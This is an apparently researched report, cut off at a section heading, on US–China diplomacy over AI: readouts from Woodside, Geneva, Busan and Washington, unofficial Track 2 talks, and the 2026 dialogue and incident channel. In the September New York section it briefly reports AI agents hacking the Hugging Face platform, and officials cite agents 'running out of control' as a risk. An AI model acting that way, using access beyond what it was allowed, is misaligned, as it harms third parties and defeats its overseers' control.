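# US–China cooperation on artificial intelligence as an item of bilateral diplomacy

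## How did AI join climate and public health on the US–China agenda?

Artificial intelligence (AI) joined the US–China diplomatic agenda in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on it. Climate change and public health were already on the two countries' list of possible areas for cooperation. Officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a two-year freeze after that meeting, which ended when Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of AI incidents. Their presidents were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami.

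The usual argument for cooperation between the United States and China, rather than a wider group, is that many global initiatives cannot succeed without both. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes this argument in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities* and says it is especially true of AI, where both countries work at the technological frontier. The strongest publicly available models are American, but Chinese models are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The lag varies by skill. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. With gaps this small, if only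 one country's companies took a precaution, the other country's companies would soon have comparable models without it.

### From a leaders' remark to a meeting of officials

A subject usually gets onto the bilateral agenda in three steps. The leaders name it when they meet. Each government then publishes its own summary of the meeting (a readout), or a fact sheet if there are results to announce. Finally, an official below the leaders is told to take the subject up. Without that instruction, the first two steps produce only statements.

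Climate and public health were on the US–China agenda by November 2022, when Biden and Xi met in Bali, but AI was not. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), Biden told Xi that the two countries must work together on climate change, global economic stability, health security and food security, and the leaders agreed to empower senior officials to carry on that work. AI was still absent in October 2023, weeks before the Woodside meeting, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken named climate, counternarcotics, public health, food security and economic stability as possible areas of cooperation, according to the Center for American Progress' *U.S.-China Cooperative Agenda*.

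The two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed there. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders affirmed the need "to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an agreement to hold government talks on AI without mentioning risk. It also says Xi named climate change and AI together as "emerging areas" in which the two countries have common interests. Both readouts present climate as a joint commitment, with a working group to carry it out. Only the American readout mentions health security, and only as something Biden stood ready to work on.

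Such differences are normal, and they make it risky to rely on one side's account. To Vima (2026) reported that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the White House presented the talks as a businesslike reset of trade, while the Chinese government presented them as the start of a multiyear framework of "strategic stability". China's foreign ministry announced the new AI dialogue a few days after the visit. At that point the White House had not formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

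The two governments can describe the same agreement in different terms. In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House wrote that the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, with the next exchange "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, the two sides agreed "on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange "in November 2026"; ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. (Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, though elsewhere the term means AI far beyond human ability.) The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI". Both accounts include the dialogue and the incident channel, so a cautious reader would treat those as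 agreed, but not the name.

The wording of the instruction to officials matters as much as the list. The September text names a dialogue and gives a month for the next exchange, while at other meetings the leaders have left much more open. The choice of officials also matters. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes the Geneva talks' drift into politics and trade to a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy officials.

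### AI on the official lists

The best-known list of areas for US–China cooperation from Trump's second term comes from his meeting with Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. According to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi saw "good potential" for joint work on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. He added that the "competent departments" should strengthen their dialogue, but didn't name a department or a date.

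This official list is Xi's. The same readout says separately that both presidents agreed to enhance cooperation in "economic, trade, energy and other fields". The American document on the meeting, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), covers tariffs, rare earths, the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and soybeans. It does not mention AI or infectious disease, so cooperation on AI at Busan was a Chinese suggestion that the American side did not put in writing. According to *AI Safety in China*, no formal talks on AI risk took place in the months that followed.

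Climate is missing from both Busan documents. Two years earlier, each government had published a paragraph on the climate crisis, and Xi had paired climate with AI. Neither Busan document gives a reason for the change, though the arrival of a new American president is an obvious possible explanation.

Most of the other items on the Busan list concern law enforcement, and the pattern continued through the following year. In Beijing in May 2026, Xi called for wider exchanges in areas that included the economy and trade, health and agriculture, as Newsgd (2026) reported. But the official Chinese list of results from September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has no item on climate or public health. AI is item seven, between joint drug investigations and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. When the presidents met in Shenzhen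 in November, Xi praised cooperation on narcotics, the repatriation of illegal immigrants and online fraud, and then called for coordination on the safety risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention climate or health.

AI therefore entered the agenda alongside climate and health, and of the three, only AI remains on the governments' most recent lists. "AI, climate and public health" is now a slightly dated description of official business, though it fits some proposals from outside government better.

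### What people outside government propose

*Resetting US-China economic relations*, an often-reprinted commentary by Barry Eichengreen (2024), puts AI regulation first and climate second among areas for cooperation. Eichengreen, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it for Project Syndicate in September 2024, and newspapers including the Oman Observer then ran it. He argues that without an agreement on AI, the two countries will race to the bottom, each shunning any regulation that might leave it behind. On climate, he argues that only the largest emitters can lead. The other items are a bargain on trade (more consumption in China, lower tariffs, a revived World Trade Organization), debt relief and green finance for poor countries, limits on competition in outer space, and the trade in fentanyl and other narcotics. The list does not include public health in the ordinary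 sense.

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, the World Economic Forum asked experts for five areas of possible cooperation. Its *What's next for US–China relations?* lists financial stability, safeguards around AI, food security, clean energy and nuclear risk. Public health is missing from this list too. Some contributors have a commercial interest in their subject. A PepsiCo executive wrote the part on food, and two managers at the solar manufacturer LONGi wrote the part on clean energy.

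Only Sun's essay, from the same weeks, connects all three subjects. Sun starts with AI and nuclear weapons, where the two governments have already affirmed that humans must keep control of decisions to use the weapons. Sun then extends "the same logic" to climate, where past cooperation had global effects, and to preparing for pandemics. Sun argues that some risks cross borders and neither country can manage them alone, so some parallel action is in each one's interest, even without goodwill and while they compete.

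All three are proposals, and none commits a government to anything. Unofficial talks don't either. Diplomats call official talks Track 1. Track 2 talks are meetings of scholars, scientists and former officials who do not speak for their governments, and in Track 1.5 talks serving officials join in a private capacity. One unofficial dialogue on the digital economy ended the day Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Its consensus paper, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), records the two delegations' agreement that AI poses systemic risks that no single country can address. The two presidents put much less about AI in writing that day. People in unofficial talks can go further because nobody has to carry out what they agree.

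### How much an agreement asks

"Cooperation" covers anything from a polite conversation to a treaty, so it helps to sort agreements by what they require of each government.

| Level | What each government takes on | Example from US–China relations | Agreed on AI by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of views | To meet and explain its position | The Geneva talks of May 2024 | The AI dialogue |
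| Notification | To tell the other side when a certain kind of event occurs | Advance notice of missile launches, so far only a proposal (World Economic Forum) | The incident channel |
| Shared practice | To do a piece of work together, or by the same method | Joint drug investigations, with dozens of arrests (Xinhua) | Nothing in the September list |
| Binding commitment | To keep to written terms for a set period | The Science and Technology Agreement of 1979, up for renewal every five years (Center for American Progress) | Nothing in the September list |

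The incident channel belongs in the second row only nominally. The two governments have agreed to establish it, but that agreement does not oblige either side to respond when the other uses it. The statement on nuclear weapons is harder to classify. It is more than an exchange of views because both governments have affirmed a principle, but a principle alone gives neither side a way to check on the other.

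A higher level does not always mean a better result. The Science and Technology Agreement had formal terms, including rules on intellectual property, but it had lapsed by the time Eichengreen wrote in September 2024. The drug investigations led to arrests in both countries, according to the Chinese government. For AI, the practical question is whether the two governments can move from the first two rows to the third, where outsiders could see that the governments had acted.

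### Two things that "AI cooperation" can mean

Some proposals for AI cooperation aim to limit the dangers of AI itself: accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and weapons that act without a human decision. Others aim to use AI on shared problems, such as forecasting extreme weather or finding new drugs. Officials often mention both aims in the same sentence. When Xi met Trump at the White House in September 2026, he proposed exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits", working together against misuse, and "using AI for good", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

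To limit the dangers of AI, each country has to disclose something about actual or potential failures in its own systems, but it need not hand over any technology. On this basis, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, who wrote the AI part of the World Economic Forum's list, suggests that the two countries agree on a common definition of an AI incident and let companies report failures anonymously through neutral bodies, while advanced chips, military uses and frontier capabilities stay off limits. Using AI together on disease or climate, by contrast, requires data, computing power and researchers who can work together, so it soon runs into the restrictions that each government places on the other.

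That may explain part of the difference in emphasis between the two governments. The American readout from Woodside confined the AI talks to risk and safety, while Chinese statements tend to include development as well. When foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced the new dialogue in May 2026, the stated aim was to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September Xi said that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". China objected to American export controls in its Woodside readout, and it has good reason to want development on the agenda because that discussion can lead to chips. But in Geneva the American delegation also spoke of harnessing AI's benefits for sustainable development, according to the White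 House.

In biology, the medical uses of AI are very hard to separate from its security risks. AI is already speeding up medical discovery. According to a text published by Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security, many scientists worry that the same progress could lower the technical barriers to biological misuse so far that small groups or even individuals gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Officials planning joint work on AI and infectious disease would have to decide, for each model and dataset, whether they were discussing medical research or biological misuse.

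## Which talks on AI came before the present dialogue?

The American and Chinese governments held one round of official AI talks before the present dialogue, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Coverage of the 2026 talks sometimes overlooks that round. The headline of a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), wrongly suggests that the two countries had not held AI talks before. According to the report's text, a commerce ministry spokesperson had called the September 2026 talks the first on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. They were also the first official AI talks under Trump. The Chinese government's website had already described the Geneva talks as a first meeting, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), as had the American broadcaster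 PBS, in *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

The Chinese government seems to treat the present dialogue as new rather than as a continuation of the earlier talks. In August 2024 it was still planning a "second round", but two years later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to "establish" an AI dialogue.

Unofficial talks among experts began earlier than Geneva, and at least one series was still running in 2026.

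### From Woodside to Geneva

The Woodside agreement of November 2023 committed neither government to much on AI. Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank in Washington, called it "a modest deliverable" and noted that the two sides had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. The presidents were more specific on other subjects, setting up a working group on narcotics and restarting several named channels between their armed forces, according to the White House. Both countries also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI that month, but it was an international statement, not a bilateral agreement.

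Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later described the Chinese position to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). He believed that Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, were convinced that the technology required some form of cooperation, and that they had authorised it. But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

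The talks took six months to arrange. Martina and Hunnicutt of Reuters reported in *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Blinken and Wang agreed to hold them when they met in Beijing in April 2024. The day before the talks, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) said their purpose was to exchange views on how each government understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI. A senior White House official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* expected no major deals and described the talks as groundwork for later rounds.

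The Americans also told Reuters that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation. That presumably included the export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese delegation brought up American restrictions anyway.

### Who met in Geneva, and what they raised

Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Commerce Department officials joined them. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, was their counterpart, according to a Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs. The Chinese team also included people from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs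 office.

Yang's department manages China's relations with the United States. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department did not lead the delegation. That choice suggests that the Chinese government saw the meeting partly in terms of the wider relationship, in which American restrictions were an obvious subject to raise.

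The next day, the White House and the Chinese government published separate readouts, which cover the same broad subject but emphasize different points.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the talks | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern |
| Benefits of AI | AI can support sustainable development in all countries, but must be safe, secure and trustworthy to do so | AI should serve people and support economic and social development |
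| International rules | Keep building a global consensus on safe AI | Let the United Nations lead, and agree on a global framework and standards |
| Complaint about the other side | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| What should follow | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed at Woodside |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The American readout does not specify the misuse. The Chinese complaint is harsher in the official English translation than in the original, with "restrictions and pressure" becoming "restrictions and repression". Neither text gives a date for another meeting.

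The two countries worked together at the United Nations despite their disagreement over it. In 2024 each led a General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's. Such resolutions are not binding, and a government can support one without telling its rival anything about its own AI systems. The Geneva talks were harder because the Americans wanted to discuss specific dangers with China, whose conduct worried them.

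### Competing explanations of the failure

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. By their account, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Sullivan thinks this happened because Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. He also thinks they cared more about using AI across their economy, so the danger of losing control of very advanced systems seemed "a bit abstract" to them.

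Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was ever uninterested in the most advanced AI or unaware of its risks. He says that it fell behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. If Sullivan is right, Chinese officials might have engaged more after seeing better evidence of the dangers, whereas if Remler is right, they already understood enough and the Americans should have expected hard bargaining.

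Another explanation is that the two delegations had different expertise. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, agrees with the Brookings commentary that American technical experts met Chinese foreign-policy officials, and adds that the Chinese side wanted export controls lifted. But the Asia Society paper finds technical expertise "sorely lacking" in Geneva and describes the people who ran the channel as generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council.

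The official lists don't fully support either version. Both heads of the American delegation held technology posts, but that doesn't mean they knew how to test an AI model. A diplomat led China's delegation, which also included the ministries and the regulator that deal with AI at home. The lists name only institutions and delegation heads, so they don't show whether either side brought people who test models.

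The Brookings commentary also says the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but this is hard to reconcile with the official record. Neither readout mentions military AI, and neither delegation list includes a defence ministry.

Ryan Hass, a former American official now at Brookings, blames the failure on poor preparation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and says the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve. His explanation fits the public record best, since American officials had announced a discussion limited to risk and safety and the Chinese readout describes a broader one. Better preparation could have exposed that gap beforehand, but it would not have settled the argument over chips. According to Singer, in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" bargain,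 in which it would have relaxed its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures.

These accounts of failure all come from Americans. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, describes Geneva as "a cautious but meaningful step" that made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the meeting ended without decisions or a joint text "as expected", and that both governments expressed satisfaction. The lack of a joint text is therefore weak evidence against Sun's view. The claim that AI became a standing item is harder to defend, since the two governments did not meet again on AI while Biden was president.

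### The second round that never took place

Sullivan and Wang held talks near Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024. According to the Chinese readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue. Beijing said only that the round would come "at an appropriate time", according to Asia News Network's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*.

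The American account is even vaguer. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions "next steps" on AI safety and risk but no second round of talks, although it lists other plans: a call between the presidents, a call between military commanders and a visit to China by Biden's climate adviser, John Podesta. The omission suggests that the AI meeting was less settled than the Chinese text implied, or that the Americans were less eager to announce it.

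The two men also repeated the argument from Geneva. Wang asked the United States to stop suppressing Chinese technology. Sullivan replied that the United States would keep preventing the use of its advanced technology against its own security.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan regarded this as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". But it is hard to credit the Geneva talks with the statement, because nuclear weapons appear in neither Geneva readout and the statement came from the presidents rather than from a second meeting of the Geneva officials.

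Biden left office in January 2025. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more hands-off view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. The Asia Society paper also gives an institutional reason, which is that the people who ran the channel did not belong to agencies with both the technical capacity and the authority to deal with advanced models. The channel depended on a few White House and State Department officials, so it was easy to lose when a new president replaced them.

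Both explanations are plausible, but they apply only to the period after the change of president. Eight months passed between Geneva and Trump's inauguration, and neither readout from August explains that delay. The American election may have contributed, since Chinese officials could not know who would carry out any agreement. The delay would also fit Sullivan's impression that they expected a long process and were in little hurry.

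### Unofficial talks on military AI

In the same month as the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for a more detailed discussion. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series of unofficial talks that began to cover AI in about 2018. The American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who spoke anonymously.

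The Chinese participants preferred to start with broad principles, the former official said, and the Americans used hypothetical cases to show why principles weren't enough. In one exercise, an imaginary country's weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot. The first country says it meant no harm and an algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon realised that nobody in a tense relationship would believe this unless the first country could point to serious earlier work on safety and openness.

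They therefore moved on to practical rules. Around 2020 they were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons. This took time because the two sides used the same terms to mean different things, and Shanahan said they understood the differences only after both had written down their definitions. They then turned to testing, and a discussion of acceptable error rates became heated when a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75%, which to the Americans meant accepting a 25% risk of an accident.

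The participants also worked on what should happen after an accident. Because neither country was likely to let the other investigate its armed forces, the group was developing standards for investigations, so that each country could trust that the cause of the other's accident had been found and fixed before the weapon returned to service. The Americans went to Thailand intending to finalise the proposed standards. They planned to turn next to the use of generative AI to make chemical and biological weapons.

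There is some evidence that this work reached officials. The American team met Pentagon staff responsible for policy and emerging technology before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. These meetings show that the team had access, but not that the Pentagon adopted anything. The evidence is weaker for the Chinese side, as one participant could only "hope" that Chinese colleagues briefed their government in the same way.

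The same participant made a much larger claim, that AI would probably not have been on the Woodside agenda without unofficial talks, because officials needed to become comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. The timing fits, since AI was still missing from Blinken's list a month before Woodside. But the claim comes from an unnamed person with a stake in the process, and the two governments were already discussing AI with other countries before they signed the Bletchley Declaration. Unofficial talks may well have helped, but there is no good evidence that they were decisive.

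### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and talks among scientists

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It was still active in the summer of 2026, when R. David Edelman, an American participant, appeared with Xiao Qian of Tsinghua at a United Nations conference in Geneva. It focuses mainly on the risk that AI could draw the two countries into a conflict neither wants. Edelman told the Brookings podcast that the participants also hear concern from both countries about terrorists or other non-state actors using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

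Edelman, who has also worked in government, argues that such talks are useful because officials do not have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. Outsiders can do that work and offer ideas, which governments can take up or disown. He describes the results as better mutual understanding and possible areas of overlap, and does not credit the dialogue with a particular government decision. Hass, who has taken part for seven years, says that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before progress comes suddenly. This makes the dialogue hard to judge from any one meeting, but participants would be likely to say the same about any process with few visible results.

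Other unofficial contacts involve scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety gather researchers and issue joint statements, and scientists from AI companies reportedly met Chinese experts in 2023. The official lists in Geneva name only government and party bodies, so company scientists can contribute something that was missing there. Private firms build most of the advanced models, and Singer argues that the American government should work closely with them on any exchange about testing, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind.

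### How the two tracks compare

Unofficial talks have lasted much longer than official ones. The official dialogue met once and did not continue under the next president, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has continued under Trump, Biden and Trump again. Its participants keep their places when an administration leaves office, and neither government has to defend what they say. Brookings attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. As of October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment still hoped the next official meeting would produce a "structured ongoing dialogue", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

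But only official talks can commit a government, and they may matter especially in China. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said at the same event that an official dialogue gives people on the Chinese side a "green light from the top" to engage. People who organise unofficial talks generally accept this limit. Edelman says unofficial talks can never claim more access than official ones, and Sun calls them a supplementary channel that can build agreement among experts and eventually support governments.

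The official talks in Geneva produced much less on paper than the Thailand group did. They yielded two separate summaries, whereas the group had draft definitions, a draft code of conduct and proposed standards for testing weapons, though neither military was obliged to use any of these. It was also harder to pass the group's work to the official track because its American members briefed the Pentagon, while the American delegation in Geneva came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

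## What have Trump and Xi agreed on AI?

Trump and Xi have made two agreements on AI that both governments have confirmed in writing. They cover the official dialogue and the incident channel, and appear in the texts both governments published after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Officials have described other points as agreed, such as "joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, but the evidence for those is a remark, an interview or one side's account.

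Diplomats and White House staff ran the 2024 Geneva talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiates trade with China, now leads the new dialogue for the United States. The first session under Trump took place during a round of trade talks.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The Daily Signal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that before the visit the two sides were considering regular talks about AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools.

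The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the main American record of the visit, does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and announces a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment. The agreement to launch an AI dialogue became public on May 19, when Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry answered a reporter's question at a regular briefing.

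The American confirmation came in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, and that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the countries were competing, but that he wanted some anyway. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. He had just described a jump in ability with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google.

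Bessent's aim was a convenient place to start because neither government has to admit that its own conduct is the danger. Guo didn't mention that aim and spoke instead of promoting AI's development and governance together, which is a much wider subject. After Beijing, both sides acknowledged that there would be a dialogue, but they had not given a common account of its purpose.

### New York, September 20

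Four months passed before officials met. Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told the agency not to expect much from a first meeting. He thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

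Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to establish a formal dialogue on AI, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent wanted to start work on protocols to help the two countries agree on the main risks. His examples were AI agents that run out of control and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

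Bessent also referred to a recent accident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools. He blamed the company's management, "not a bunch of agents", and added that laboratories could slow their research whenever they wanted. His view matters for the dialogue because a government that holds companies responsible for such accidents will need information from them before it can warn anyone else.

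The Chinese government confirmed the session but said less about it. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported this the next day. At a commerce ministry briefing on September 24, spokesperson He Yadong listed several subjects of the trade talks, including tariff cuts and the new boards, and announced "multiple points of consensus". The Global Times report covers AI in one separate sentence, which mentions no result or hotline. Neither He Yadong's account nor Bessent's mentions the definition that Triolo expected.

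One advantage of moving to the trade channel is that a vice premier and a treasury secretary have far more authority than the department head and senior director who met in Geneva, and they meet regularly on other business. But they are not AI specialists, and neither government's statement names the experts who came with them. The same officials also now handle AI safety alongside tariffs and technology restrictions, so either side could try to trade one for the other, which is harder when separate officials handle them.

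### Washington, September 23–25

The state visit produced the only pair of official texts from 2026 in which both governments set out the AI agreement. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese text is Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), a list of eight points.

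| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | An "exchange", by November 2026 | A "dialogue", in November 2026 |
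| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel | Agreed to establish a communication channel |

Both texts give the dialogue the same purpose, which includes AI's benefits. At Woodside in 2023, the American side described the planned talks as covering only risk and safety, so its wording has moved closer to China's. Both texts also refer to the "next" meeting, which suggests that both governments count the September 20 session as the first. These similarities are more informative than the dispute over the technology's name, in which Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

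The differences in date and wording affect what would count as keeping the promise. China named a month and called the next meeting a dialogue. The White House left room for an earlier date and used the looser word "exchange", which could cover a conversation between the presidents. The Korea Times wrote that the White House line appeared to refer to the Trump–Xi meeting planned for Shenzhen.

In the Chinese list, the trade item ends with the two presidents giving instructions to carry out what their negotiators had agreed, but the AI item has no such instruction and doesn't name a responsible ministry. Neither government specified how often the dialogue would meet, who would attend or what would count as an incident.

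According to a separate paragraph at the end of the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum and the AI channel are therefore different undertakings, at least on paper.

Within days, people close to the two governments were explaining the dialogue in incompatible ways. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing rather than an official, told a state broadcaster that talks between the two countries would give the global governance of AI "dual-engine" leadership (China Media Group, 2026, *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心*).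 An exchange of warnings would be compatible with both views, but a joint standard for testing models might not be if other countries were expected to adopt it.

### What Bessent said the dialogue would cover

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on November 10, when he addressed the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

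Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices on evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. His list also included the incident channel, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarised the text released by the Treasury.

This list differs from the one he gave in May. His main concern then was non-state actors, who do not appear in either report of the speech, while model testing is now prominent. The two aims are compatible, since a test before release can show whether a model would help a terrorist. But testing requires more disclosure. The two governments can agree that terrorists should not have powerful models and still tell each other nothing, whereas an exchange on testing requires each to describe how it looks for dangers,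 and perhaps what it has found.

Of the items on the list, China had confirmed only the incident channel and the dialogue itself in writing, in September. The rest were Bessent's expectations. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade, science and technology, and people-to-people contacts, and for careful management of differences. The report includes no comment from him on testing or human judgment.

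Two days later China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-run newspaper, welcomed dialogue to control risks and prevent misuse. It also said the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Bessent had told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said that their interests would not always coincide.

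### Shenzhen, November 19

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump's opening remarks covered Iran, the Strait of Hormuz, the trade balance and American farmers, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). With so many other subjects to discuss, the presidents can't have had much time for AI.

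Trump and Xi discussed AI, and each side described the outcome in its own terms. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had already said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

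Trump was the one who changed position. In May he found it hard to reconcile guardrails with competition, and in September he was still reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. By November he was describing joint guardrails as necessary. But little can be concluded from this, because "guardrails" could mean anything from a shared principle to a limit on what companies may release, and "human control" is almost as vague. The two phrases may well describe the same conversation, but they don't commit either government to a particular step.

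Bessent gave a third version the next day, after returning from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (November 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

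### The session promised for November

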